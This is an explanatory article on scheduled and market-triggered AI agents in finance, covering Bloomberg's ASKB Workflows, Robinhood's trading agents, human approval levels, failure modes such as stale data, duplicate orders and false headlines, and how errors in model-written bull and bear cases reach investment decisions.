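# Scheduled and condition-triggered AI agents in finance: failures, human oversight and audit

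## What are scheduled and condition-triggered AI workflows in finance?

Scheduled and condition-triggered AI workflows are saved financial analyses that software reruns without a person starting them, at a set time or when the market meets a condition the user chose. An agent, which is a language model with tools to fetch data and take actions over several steps, carries out each run. Some workflows end in a document, such as a fund manager's briefing before the market opens, while others end in an order to buy or sell. Bloomberg, whose Terminal supplies data, news and messaging to professional investors, offers workflows that write documents. Robinhood, a US retail broker, is among the firms that let agents trade.

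The industry has no single definition of an agent, according to *Agentic AI For Finance*, a practical guide from the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code sets the steps in advance, from agents, which have much more freedom over their steps. OpenAI distinguishes only between agents and a single exchange with a model. The guide predicts that finance will mostly adopt the more scripted designs, because tightly regulated firms value control and predictability. The products described below combine features of workflows and agents. A person sets the task and when it runs, and the model has some freedom in choosing which data to fetch and a good deal in interpreting them.

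### One run from start to finish

Suppose an investor holds a share that closed yesterday at $50 and wants a workflow to review it whenever it falls 8% in a day. This morning it trades at $46, a fall of (50 − 46) / 50, or 8%, so the workflow starts.

The investor had already written a template, a saved set of instructions for an analysis that the software can rerun on other companies or dates. The investor's template is for setting out the bull and bear cases, the arguments for and against owning a share. It leaves the company's name blank so that the investor can reuse it for the next share that falls. The CFA Institute divides good instructions into five parts: the model's role, the task and how to measure success at it, the constraints, guidance on which tools to use, and the format of the answer. Its example, for an agent that proposes bond trades, includes instructions to cite a source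 for every metric, to abort if the price data are more than 24 hours old, and to try a second data vendor if the first returns an error.

The trigger is the time or data condition that starts the workflow. In this example, an ordinary program can compare the live price with yesterday's close and call the agent only when the gap reaches 8%. Alternatively, a clock can start the agent every few minutes, and the agent checks the price itself and stops if the gap is smaller. The two designs are hard to tell apart from the outside. When Robinhood (2026) announced its own agents, one of its examples was a standing instruction to check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions hold. That is a time trigger, because the clock starts the agent, which then checks the market conditions.

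The agent then retrieves data using a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the inputs it requires. The model writes out a tool's name and inputs, the firm's own code, not the model, runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as text. The cycle then repeats. The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page for customers, include real-time quotes with the previous close for up to 20 shares, the customer's open positions, and the cash available to spend. For an 8% fall, the agent would also need the day's news, the company's latest filings and perhaps analysts' notes, and a professional firm might add its own internal research. Research agents often run several searches, assess whether the results are enough to answer the question, and search again if not. The investor therefore does not know beforehand exactly which documents the analysis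 will rest on.

The model then writes the synthesis, which combines several sources into one account or verdict. In the example, it might weigh a lost contract (bear) against a share price that already reflects the loss (bull) and conclude that the investor should hold. Designers can add steps here. In one pattern in the CFA Institute guide, a second model criticises the draft and sends it back until it passes, for up to a fixed number of rounds. In another, several models answer the same question at the same time, and the software takes a majority vote or averages their scores.

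The last step is the output, which can be a report to a person or an order. The same guide describes a hypothetical "intraday alert engine" that produces reports. It monitors a newsfeed and has a model classify each headline. If the news looks likely to move prices, the engine calculates the effect on the portfolio's value at risk (an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day) and alerts the trading desk. Less urgent headlines go into a newsletter. Orders at Robinhood involve a few more tool calls, including one that simulates the order and returns any warnings, one that places it, and one that cancels an order that is still open.

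### How this differs from older trading programs

Automatic trading is decades older than language models. A simple rule-based program for the same share might sell 100 shares if the price falls 8% below yesterday's close. The code fixes both the condition and the response, so anyone who can read it knows what the program will do at any price, and can run it on ten years of past prices to see what it would have done. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, professional investors have long had programs that sift data, spot signals and trade on them, sometimes within milliseconds, but only a few technically skilled retail investors could build anything similar. Retail investors can now set up automated trading with a written prompt.

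In the agent workflow, the condition can still be a line of code, but the response cannot, because it depends on which documents the agent retrieves and how the model interprets them. The same template might produce "buy more" after one 8% fall and "sell" after the next, and the investor could not predict which from the template alone. This dependence on documents is also the workflow's appeal, because a rule that looks only at prices cannot distinguish an accounting scandal from a bad day for the whole sector, while a model that reads the news might.

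Not every instruction to an agent uses this freedom. One sample prompt in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells the agent to buy $100 of a share every time it drops 2% or more in a day. This is a conventional rule written in English, which the model mostly has to translate. Another prompt gives the agent a more open-ended task, building a bull and bear thesis from news, social sentiment and recent quotes. The running example combines a fixed trigger with an open-ended response. The condition can also be open-ended. The Hindustan Times article mentions agents that monitor the president's social-media posts for market signals, where the model has to judge what counts as a signal.

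### Notify, ask, or act alone

The harm a bad run can do depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do with its conclusion. This authority can be divided into three levels.

- **Notify.** The agent delivers the bull and bear cases and stops. If the investor decides to sell, the investor places the order.
- **Ask for approval.** The agent prepares an order to sell 100 shares, and the order waits at an approval gate, a point at which nothing further happens until a person accepts or rejects it.
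- **Act alone.** The agent sends the order to the market. The investor finds out afterwards, from a notification or from the account history.

All three cases can use the same template, retrieval and synthesis. The level is a setting on the final step, and a user can sometimes change it with one tap.

An agent that acts alone may still have hard limits, which are caps that ordinary code enforces and the model cannot change. The CFA Institute guide gives the example of a gatekeeper that blocks any trade larger than 5% of the portfolio, and it separates such controls from constraints written into the model's instructions. The same distinction applies to approval, since a template instruction such as "check with me before trading" works only if the model follows it, while an approval requirement enforced by the broker's software applies regardless of what the model does.

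### Bloomberg's ASKB Workflows

ASKB is a conversational interface to the Bloomberg Terminal. When a user types a question, several agents search Bloomberg's data, news, company documents and research in parallel and combine what they find. Bloomberg introduced ASKB as a beta in February 2026 with a feature named ASKB Workflows. According to Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), a user describes a multi-step task, such as preparing for a company's results or for a meeting, and specifies its objectives, structure and tone. The user can save the workflow as a template in a library, rerun it on other companies or periods, and share it with colleagues.

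At that stage a person still had to start each run. In April Bloomberg published a roadmap that would change this. According to AI Magazine's *How Bloomberg is Using Agentic AI for Complex Workflows*, users would be able to schedule recurring research tasks or have certain market triggers start them. A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*, which includes an interview with Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, lists the intended uses: morning briefs, weekly "health checks" on an investment thesis, and reports before and after earnings.

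Bloomberg has since added schedules. In its August release, Bloomberg (2026) gave the example of a user asking for a macroeconomic brief every weekday morning, and added that a workflow built on the desktop could be scheduled and run from a phone. Bloomberg did not mention market triggers in that release or in *The Next Evolution of ASKB* (2026), the 15 October release that moved ASKB from beta to general availability. The October release covers the interface as a whole and does not discuss Workflows by name. A Terminal user can therefore have bull and bear cases ready at seven every morning, but it remains uncertain whether the 8% fall can start the run.

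With the October release, ASKB can also search three months of a client's own Bloomberg chat messages, along with watchlists and uploaded files, and use them in a synthesis once the client enables this. For the falling share, the bear case could include what a contact at another firm wrote about the company last week, alongside the filings and published research.

Bloomberg says ASKB's authority is limited to notifying users. Barlow told A-Team Insight that the tasks currently gather and synthesise data and return it to the user, who makes the decisions. The existing templates produce "something more like a report or preparation materials". He said he could imagine such systems doing more, though he expected "the human to be the one directing". Bloomberg also runs automatic checks on the answers, for instance on whether a number in a summary came from the cited source. It does not publish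 accuracy figures for ASKB.

### Robinhood's agents and other brokers

Robinhood, by contrast, started by letting agents place orders. In May 2026 it let customers connect an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate investment account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use external services. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reported that the beta covered only stock trading, with options and crypto to follow, and that customers received a push notification for every trade. The separate account limits what an agent can spend. According to Robinhood, the agent can place trades only in that account but can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts.

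This first version had loose approval requirements. Robinhood (2026) wrote at the launch that agents would preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Its help page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Taken literally, this means the agent's authority depended on what the customer had typed to it.

Robinhood announced the second version, Robinhood Agents, on 29 September 2026. It sits inside the broker's own app and needs no technical setup. For the Fortune article *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) watched a demonstration in which the user named the agent, picked one of three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and typed instructions as simple as buying $200 of Ford stock. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. For a monthly fee, mostly $5 to $10, they can add data feeds to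 the agent's retrieval step, including options activity, trades by members of Congress, and a detector of shares going viral on social media.

Customers can turn approval of the agent's orders on or off. Robinhood wrote that the setting is on by default, appears during setup and can be changed at any time. This differs from Roberts's description of confirmation as something users can opt for. When the share falls, the agent prepares an order and waits for the customer to approve it on their phone, unless the customer has turned approval off. In that case the agent trades without asking, using only the money in its account, and Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the result.

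The scheduled part is a feature called Loops, which has the agent carry out a strategy repeatedly, around the clock, until the customer switches it off. Robinhood's announcement listed both the agents and Loops as "coming soon", although Roberts wrote the same day as though customers would have the whole service that week. At the end of October, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still had that label next to Loops. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the pre-release terms for employees who tested the agent, gives some idea of the design. Under those terms, an "automation" could run as often as every minute, or in response to market conditions, and could place one or more trades each time. If the tester had turned approvals off, it could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it. The feature released to customers may differ.

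Some retail investors already run scheduled agents without waiting for Loops, since any customer with an outside agent can set the schedule on their own computer. The Hindustan Times article describes Colin Edsman, a hairstylist who runs several Claude agents from a laptop. One regularly scans the market for promising shares, another checks his open positions each day before the close, and a third writes a weekly performance report. The checking and reporting agents are similar to Bloomberg's workflows. By contrast, Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor with an account at the broker Public, has an agent that places trades without his involvement. It searches options data for large, aggressive trades, scores them, checks the best one against a list of criteria and then buys.

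Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as competitors that offer the same kind of connection, and the Wall Street Journal report adds Webull and Moomoo. Moomoo opened to agents in April, a month before Robinhood. With these connections, the broker supplies the data and the order tools, while the template and the trigger are in software that the customer chose and set up. Robinhood Agents is unusual in providing all four, and Roberts considers it the first trading agent for non-technical users that a broker has offered to a very large customer base.

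### How many people use them

There are few hard numbers, and most come from the companies selling the product. Robinhood reported on 29 September 2026 that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts since May. That is about 0.5% of the roughly 29 million customers that Roberts gives for the firm. Opening an account is weak evidence of use, because an agent may never have traded in it.

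Robinhood wrote that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. A tool use can be a price lookup or a balance check, though Roberts's article described all of these uses as "transacting". Across 150,000 accounts, 30 million uses come to about 200 per account per day, which looks much more like software polling prices than people or agents placing orders. The number of actual trades is not public.

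Neil McDonald, the US chief executive of Moomoo, estimated that agents could execute some 20% of his firm's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article. This is an executive's forecast about his own product. Agents' share of volume can also be much larger than their share of customers if the customers who adopt them trade the most. There is no comparable estimate for Bloomberg. Its chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, said in the Bloomberg release of October that no earlier Terminal functionality had spread as fast as ASKB, but the release contains no count of users or scheduled workflows.

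Professionals seem more hesitant to let agents handle orders. At its AI summit in April, Bloomberg polled more than 100 senior decision-makers from UK financial firms. A-Team Insight reported that half named invented facts and numerical errors as their main barrier to adopting AI, and another 27% pointed to a lack of explainability. An audience poll at a vendor's event is weak evidence, although such an audience would probably lean towards enthusiasm. In late November, St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, an article for the trade publication WatersTechnology, that institutional traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. Traders have an obvious stake in that forecast, but it is consistent with the products on sale. Bloomberg's workflows for professionals deliver a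 report to a person, while a retail customer with $3,000 and a laptop can already let an agent trade alone.

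## How can a saved template or a trigger go wrong?

A person who sees a share 75% below yesterday's price will usually look for an explanation before selling, but an automatic workflow will do so only if its designer added that step. Most of the failures below are ordinary software faults that predate language models, and simple checks catch many of them. Agents add further risks because they run more slowly and depend on a model that its vendor can change.

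### Wrong or late data

Suppose an investor holds 100 shares at $400 and has a rule to sell everything if the price falls 8% below the previous close. The company splits its shares four for one, so the investor now has 400 shares at $100, still worth $40,000. Data vendors normally divide the old prices by four so that they can be compared with the new ones. If the vendor makes this adjustment a day late, the rule compares today's $100 with yesterday's $400, calculates a fall of (400 − 100) / 400, or 75%, and sells all the shares even though the holding has not lost value.

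Data validation, meaning code that tests each figure before anything acts on it, is the check for this. The code could look up whether a split took effect that morning. It could also stop the run and ask a person whenever a price moves by more than, say, 40% in a day, which would catch misplaced decimal points too. The lookup is still necessary because a special dividend of $5 on a $50 share would not reach that limit, though the price falls by about 10% at no loss to the holder. An agent that reads the news before selling might find the split announcement on its own, depending on what it retrieves.

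Late data can cause a false alarm or hide a real fall in price. A feed that freezes at $50 hides a fall to $46, and a feed that runs 15 minutes behind can report a fall that is already over. Code can catch both problems by comparing the time stamp on each price with the clock. In the sample bond template from the CFA Institute, the agent must return DATA_STALE if both of its data vendors fail, so the user doesn't get an analysis of old numbers. The template's 24-hour limit on the age of prices may suit a bond idea, but a trigger based on a share's price during the day needs a limit of seconds or minutes.

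### A condition that does not match the intention

The rule "Sell if it falls 8%" does not specify the starting point or the period. The user might mean 8% below yesterday's close, today's high or the purchase price. A share that drops 3% a day for three days ends 8.7% below where it began without triggering a rule that measures one-day falls. An investor who wants protection against bad news at one company may not want to sell when the whole market is falling. When the user types the rule in English, the model has to pick one of these readings, and the user may never see which one it picked.

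A precise condition can still have consequences the user did not intend. Robinhood's sample instruction to buy $100 of a stock every day it falls by 2% or more has no end date and no limit on total spending, so it keeps buying on such days throughout a long decline.

A dry run catches many of these mistakes. The user runs the trigger on past prices with the order step disconnected, then reads the list of dates when it would have fired. The three-day slide would be missing from that list, and a market-wide crash might be on it. A dry run is a less reliable test of the agent's response than of the trigger, because the model may produce a different answer next time, and its training data may include what happened to the company afterwards.

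### Firing too often, or not at all

A share that falls to $46 and stays there satisfies the 8% condition all day. A workflow that checks every minute of the six-and-a-half-hour US trading session could trigger up to 390 times. If it tries to sell 100 shares each time, it could try to sell 39,000 in total. Developers usually prevent this by having the code record that the trigger has fired and rearm it only once the price has recovered or a new day has begun.

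Retries can cause the same problem on a smaller scale when an agent sends an order, receives no confirmation, and sends the order again. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, suffered a large loss in 2012 because a program kept sending orders for requests it had already filled. Code can attach a unique identifier to each order so that the broker can reject duplicates. A dry run shows how often a trigger would have fired, and a hard cap on orders per day limits the damage if that count is wrong.

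A workflow can also fail to run because a login expires, a data service goes down, or a laptop goes to sleep. The last is a risk for anyone who runs agents from a laptop, as the hairstylist Colin Edsman does. A workflow can also run at the wrong time because the US and the UK change their clocks on different dates. New York is usually five hours behind London, but only four for a few weeks each year. A brief scheduled for 2 p.m. in London usually arrives half an hour before the New York market opens, but in those weeks it would arrive half an hour after the opening.

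A missing alert is harder to notice than a missing morning brief, because a broken workflow and a quiet market both produce no alerts. A regular signal that the workflow is still running, called a heartbeat, can distinguish the two. It could be a message after each market close giving the number of checks made and the time and value of the last price, since a program can run for weeks on a frozen price feed. A separate service, preferably on another machine, should raise the alarm if the message doesn't arrive, because few people would notice its absence.

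### True when checked, false when the order goes out

*Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of security weaknesses in agents, describes a problem that programmers call time of check to time of use, in which an agent reads the state of something in one step and acts on it in a later step, assuming that nothing has changed in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes follow-up work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click. Security researchers usually worry about an attacker who makes the change on purpose, but in markets the change can happen without an attacker because prices move all the time.

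In a financial workflow, an agent may spend several minutes reading filings, and an approval gate can add hours to the delay. In the running example, the trigger fires at $46 and the agent recommends selling. The investor approves the order at lunch, when the share is back at $49.50, only 1% below yesterday's close. Code can catch this by rechecking the price just before sending the order and cancelling if the condition no longer holds. An approval request should also expire after a set time.

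Gaps between checks cause a related loss. Suppose an investor wants to sell if a share falls to $90, and the agent checks the price every 30 minutes. At 10:00 the share trades at $91. At 10:30 it trades at $82, and the agent sells at about that price, $8 or about 9% below the intended one. On 100 shares, the investor receives about $800 less than planned. The price may have passed $90 at 10:02, 28 minutes before the agent sold. If the price had instead dipped to $88 at 10:10 and returned to $93 by 10:30, the agent would not have sold at all.

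A dry run on minute-by-minute prices would reveal both problems, but one on half-hourly prices would miss them. An ordinary stop order, which the broker's system monitors, reacts much faster than an agent that runs every half hour, but it can also sell well below $90 if the share opens there after bad overnight news. Setting a minimum price prevents such a sale but may leave the investor holding a share that keeps falling.

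### Templates that no longer fit

Templates can go out of date gradually, whereas triggers tend to fail at a particular moment. A template written in 2021 might assume that cash earns almost nothing, or compare a company with three rivals, one of which has since been taken over. The workflow still runs, and the report looks much as it did before. The simplest check is an expiry date, say after six months, when the software stops running the template until a person has reread it. This is crude, since an assumption can fail the day after a review, but it guarantees that someone looks at the instructions again.

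Templates are meant to be reused, so it is harder to avoid running one on the wrong company. An analyst who covers manufacturers might write a template that divides net debt by operating profit and counts a high ratio towards the bear case. The ratio means little for a bank, whose business is borrowing from depositors and lending the money on. A person doing the sums by hand would probably notice this and stop, but a model may produce a number and a fluent paragraph about it. The template should list the sectors it suits, and code should compare that list with the company's classification before each run. A dry run on a company the analyst knows well is a useful second check.

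Sharing a template spreads its mistakes. Suppose a template takes its debt figure from a data field that leaves out leases, and twelve colleagues adopt it. All thirteen users will understate the obligations of any retailer that rents its shops, and if two of them compare results, their agreement will look like confirmation. If colleagues have separate copies, a later correction to the original won't reach them, while a central version passes both corrections and new mistakes to everyone at once. A second person should do a dry run before a template enters a shared library, and each report should include the version of the template used.

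### When the vendor changes the model or the data

A workflow can change even when nobody edits the template. A data vendor might switch a field called "earnings" from reported to adjusted figures, or start giving revenue in millions instead of thousands. Data validation catches this if the code regularly fetches a few past values and compares them with the figures the user already knows.

Changes to the model are harder to see. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses that term for changes that materially affect a system's behaviour without public disclosure. The paper examines the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to models. All nine offer version identifiers, but only five document one that a customer can pin, so that the workflow keeps calling the same version. Only two list which dated version each general model name currently refers to. DeepSeek has offered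 the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while moving it through several versions of the model. Customers could have learned of at least one of those upgrades, but only by reading DeepSeek's changelog. Pinning a version helps, but a provider can still change the safety filters, hidden instructions or routing around the same model.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's account of three bugs in 2025 that degraded one of its Claude models with no change to the interface. One, a routing error, affected up to 16% of requests. In a small test of their own, they gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models. Database and login functions were stable across models, but structured output was not, and one model wrapped the requested data in an extra layer. In a trading workflow, code that looks for the word "sell" in a fixed place might find nothing after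 such a change. One model also passed a test one day and failed it the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so normal randomness could also explain it.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing company AI systems, points out that such drift produces no error message, so monitoring that looks only at errors and response times will miss it. It recommends running saved test prompts continuously and not just at each release. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives a simple measure for comparing versions:

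D = P(g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x))

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t of the system gives for case x, such as an answer, a refusal or permission to act, and D is the probability that the next version gives a different one. An investor could apply the same measure to verdicts. If a new version changes the verdict on 6 of 40 saved cases, D is 6/40, or 0.15, and the investor reads those six. Some of the changes may be improvements. D does not capture cases where the verdict stays "hold" for new and wrong reasons, so someone also has to score the content. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, it helps to run the old version twice first. If those two runs differ on five cases, six changes are little evidence that the new version behaves differently.

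### Triggers that read the news

Some triggers fire on a headline instead of a price, so a false headline can do a lot of damage. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost 143 points, or 1%, in two minutes, according to the Press Herald. The fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, a broader index, Miedema reported in *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*. The Associated Press (2013) announced the hack at 1:12 p.m., about four minutes after the tweet. The Trade's *Don’t make a hash of it!* also put the recovery at about four minutes.

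The part automated trading played is much less certain. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, stated as fact that a program searching for words such as "explosion" and "White House" started the selling, but noted that regulators had not identified the firm running it. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, reported that Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, found that high-speed traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most of their programs respond within milliseconds, so Hunsader thought that people traded first and the programs then joined the selling. The timing supports his view, but a program that checked Twitter every half-minute could also have taken 15 seconds. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, thought it "likely" that fast traders had profited in both directions, but he offered no trading data in *Meltdown Moments*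 (2013).

There is better evidence that programs trade on misread news in general. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2018), in *First to "Read" the News*, studied software that scores news articles for traders, and used the software's mistakes to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the news. Wrong scores moved prices only slightly, and the market quickly reversed those moves.

The second, larger episode began on the morning of 7 April 2025, when a television host asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, about a 90-day pause in President Trump's new tariffs. Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. Czopek (2025) reconstructed the next two hours in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*. Share prices began to climb at 10:09. At 10:11 an account on X with nearly 700 followers posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for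 every country except China. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim two minutes later, the television channel CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC's report. At 10:33 CNBC reported that the White House had called the claim "fake news".

The S&P 500 gained more than $2.5 trillion in value within seven minutes and had lost it again after 15 minutes, according to NDTV's *This Is Madness*. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described an 8% swing in about 30 minutes. The durations probably differ because the two reports use different start and end points. The index closed down only 0.2%.

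The speed of the move suggests that programs took part, but none of these reports identifies whose orders moved the price. People certainly reacted, since NDTV's report begins with a trader shouting the headline across a trading floor. The headline's origin is also unknown. The small account later said that trading desks had been sending the headline out since 10:09, before its own post.

An obvious way to check a news trigger is to look for a second source. According to Rogow, some traders' programs avoided the 2013 fall because they looked for confirmation of the tweet, found none and shut themselves off. The same check could easily have failed in 2025. An agent searching for the tariff headline might have found it on X, CNBC, Reuters and Benzinga, a financial news service, but these sources were not independent. CNBC was repeating a claim circulating on X, and Reuters was repeating CNBC.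 404 Media's *'Benzinga' News Service That Falsely Reported a Possible 90-Day Break in Tariffs* reported that Benzinga later blamed posts on X.

The price movement was also poor confirmation of the headline. The owner of the larger X account told the Wall Street Journal that the movement had helped persuade them the headline was credible, but traders may have been buying because they had seen the same headline. An agent with a price trigger can make the same mistake. If a false report pushes a share down 8%, the trigger fires and the agent searches for a reason. It finds the false report, and the report and the price drop seem to support each other.

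A useful second source therefore has to be independent of the first, such as the interview itself, an official statement or a company filing. Asking a model whether the headline sounded plausible would not have helped much, because two days later Trump did announce a 90-day delay for some tariffs. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that both traces where a report came from and looks for confirmation elsewhere. They tested three recent models, and all three sold their whole position after a fake headline and again after the fake press release that cost the US company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Commercial products may have checks that these academic designs lack.

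Confirmation took roughly four minutes in 2013 and 24 minutes in 2025. A workflow that only notifies has little reason to wait, since it can send the headline at once and mark it as unconfirmed. A workflow that trades will miss part of the move if it waits and the news is true. A retail investor probably loses little by waiting, because faster traders will usually have moved the price before the agent has finished reading.

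## How do errors in a model's bull and bear cases reach an investment decision?

Even when a trigger fires at the right moment on accurate prices, the workflow can give bad advice because the model has misread a document or left out something important. The bull and bear format makes such mistakes harder to notice. In the designs described below, both cases use the same extracted figures, so an early error appears in both, even though they look like two separate opinions.

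### One wrong figure, from table to saved note

Suppose the company whose share fell from $50 to $46 reported earnings per share of $0.60 this quarter, down 25% from $0.80 in the same quarter last year. The report shows the two quarters in adjacent columns of a table, and the model mixes them up. It reads the earnings as rising from $0.60 to $0.80, an increase of 33%.

In the bull case, earnings have now grown by a third and the share costs only 14 times annual earnings ($46 divided by four quarters of $0.80), when the correct multiple is 19. In the bear case, such fast growth can't last and the falling price shows that other investors doubt it. That argument is reasonable, but it is still based on the mistaken growth figure. The real bear case, that earnings are shrinking, is missing. A model that weighs these two cases will probably recommend buying, and an investor who reads both may be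 somewhat reassured to find the same earnings growth in the bear case.

The workflow then saves a note that the company earned $0.80 a share. Next quarter the company earns $0.66, up 10% from the true $0.60. The next run compares $0.66 with the saved $0.80 and reports a fall of 17.5%. The misread table, which had already produced a case for buying after a bad quarter, now produces a case for selling even though earnings rose.

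### Kinds of error

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of ways to detect model errors, sorts mistakes in summaries of financial texts into ten categories, including wrong numbers, facts attached to the wrong company, dropped negations, invented causes and lost qualifiers. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, adds errors in combining evidence, such as inventing a trend over several years or missing a conflict between values in two documents. For a bull and bear workflow, five broad groups are enough, and they should be kept separate because no single check will catch them all.

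| Error | What the source contains | What the synthesis contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Nothing about a share buyback | "The company announced a $200 million buyback" |
| Wrong period or unit | Debt of $450 million | "Debt of $450,000" |
| Inverted sentiment | "We do not expect margins to recover this year" | "Management expects margins to recover this year" |
| Omission | A note that one customer provides 60% of sales | No mention of the customer |
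| False balance | The auditor doubts the company will survive, while its chief executive is optimistic | One bear point and one bull point, with equal weight |

A template that requires three arguments on each side can directly cause false balance, because the model will usually supply three for each, however lopsided the evidence is. *From Tokens to Semantics* defines a hallucination as a claim that the source contradicts or does not support. By that definition, a report can leave out the 60% customer or present false balance without containing a hallucination, since every sentence in it can be true.

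Published error rates depend heavily on the task. *FAITH* (2025) tested whether models' answers contradict the tables in real annual reports. *FinVerBench* (2026), a later benchmark on errors in financial statements, reports that the top models in *FAITH* got 95.6% of simple lookups right but almost none of the calculations that involved several variables. Newer models are probably better at this. Even so, there is little reason to have a model do the arithmetic when it can pick out the figures and pass them to ordinary code. That would not have helped with the swapped columns, because the code would have correctly calculated a 33% rise from $0.60 to $0.80.

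### Small error rates over many reports

Suppose each report contains 12 figures and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are right is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

so about 89% of reports are free of error and 11% have at least one wrong figure. A nightly run over 40 companies then yields 40 × 0.114, or four to five faulty reports. The chance that all 40 are clean is below 1%. At the 95.6% accuracy that models reached on *FAITH*'s lookups, only 58% of reports would be clean and about 17 of the 40 would be faulty. It takes 99.9% accuracy per figure to get down to one faulty report every two runs.

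Errors in a real report are unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a table's heading, for example, may get every figure in the table wrong. When errors cluster like this, the average number of wrong figures stays the same, but fewer reports contain them. In the extreme, where all 12 figures are right or wrong together, only 1% of reports are faulty, but every figure in those reports is wrong. Many wrong figures also don't change the verdict. If one faulty report in five had a wrong verdict, the 99% model would produce about one wrong verdict per run, and nothing in the run would show which company it was.

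### Two readers of the same extract

Adding a second model to catch errors helps less when both models tend to make the same ones. If each model reaches a wrong verdict 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. If all their errors come from one bad extract that both rely on, both are wrong 10% of the time, the same rate as one model alone.

Most real set-ups fall somewhere between. Let s be the chance that the shared extract is bad and misleads both readers, and r the chance that a reader makes its own mistake on a good extract. Then

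P(one given reader is wrong) = s + (1 − s)r

P(both are wrong) = s + (1 − s)r²

If each reader's total error rate stays at 10% and half of it comes from the extract (s = 5%), both readers are wrong in about 5.3% of cases, over five times the 1% for independent readers. Even s = 1% nearly doubles the independent figure, to 1.8%. Errors from the extract account for most of these joint errors because adding a second reader does nothing to reduce them.

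A shared error is also harder to spot. Two readers working from the same bad extract tend to give the same wrong answer, without the disagreement that often reveals separate mistakes. A second reader is therefore much more useful if it starts from the original filing.

Using a different model also helps, though the benefit varies widely. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had pairs of models judge whether answers written by GPT-4 contained a mistake. A referee who always sided with whichever model was right would have removed between 18% and 77% of the judging errors, with larger reductions when the two models came from different companies. No such referee exists, but having the models argue is an attempt to get some of the same benefit.

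### How bull and bear agents work

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known version of this design. Four analyst agents write separate reports on the company's finances, social-media sentiment, news and price patterns. A bull agent and a bear agent read these reports and argue in plain language for a set number of rounds. A facilitator agent then reads the debate and records which side prevailed. A trader agent turns the result into a proposed trade, three risk agents discuss it, and a "fund manager", which is also a model rather than a person, gives approval.

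The design has spread widely. Wang and Saxena report that its code had over 100,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub by October 2026. They also report that one decision takes more than four minutes.

Xiao and colleagues worried about a "telephone effect", in which details get lost or distorted as agents pass them along in a long conversation, so they had the agents write structured reports to a shared record and look up what they need there. The record preserves figures as they were written, including wrong ones. In the running example, the report on the company's finances would list earnings of $0.80, and both debaters would find that figure there. The debate as described has no step in which they go back to the filing.

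In a simulation using share prices from January to March 2024, the system earned more than simply holding the shares and more than four mechanical trading rules. Xiao and colleagues partly credit the debate. But none of the strategies it was compared with used a language model, so the simulation does not show how the same system would have performed without the debate.

AlBarrak's *Generate institutional-style stock price targets and BUY/HOLD/SELL alerts with ChatGPT and Gemini*, a template on the automation platform n8n, has a simpler bull-and-bear step. ChatGPT and Gemini each analyse the share using the same financial data and news. If their verdicts differ, or their price targets are more than 20% of the share price apart, the workflow runs a tie-breaker in which ChatGPT argues the bull case and Gemini argues the bear case, then averages the two results. The roles are fixed, so ChatGPT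 has to argue for the share even if it has just recommended selling.

Suppose both models work from the swapped columns and use annual earnings of $3.20 a share instead of the correct $2.40. The bull side values the share at 17 times earnings, or $54.40, and the bear side at 13 times, or $41.60. The average is $48, slightly above the $46 market price. With the correct earnings, the same multiples give $40.80 and $31.20, and the average is $36, or 22% below the market price. Averaging evens out the difference between the bull and bear valuations but does not reduce the error they share. If only one side had the wrong figure, averaging would halve that side's error.

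The tie-breaker also runs only when the models disagree, so it doesn't run when an error leads both to "buy" at similar prices. The template's confidence score takes agreement between the models into account, so a report can score well because both models used the same wrong number.

### Does debate remove errors?

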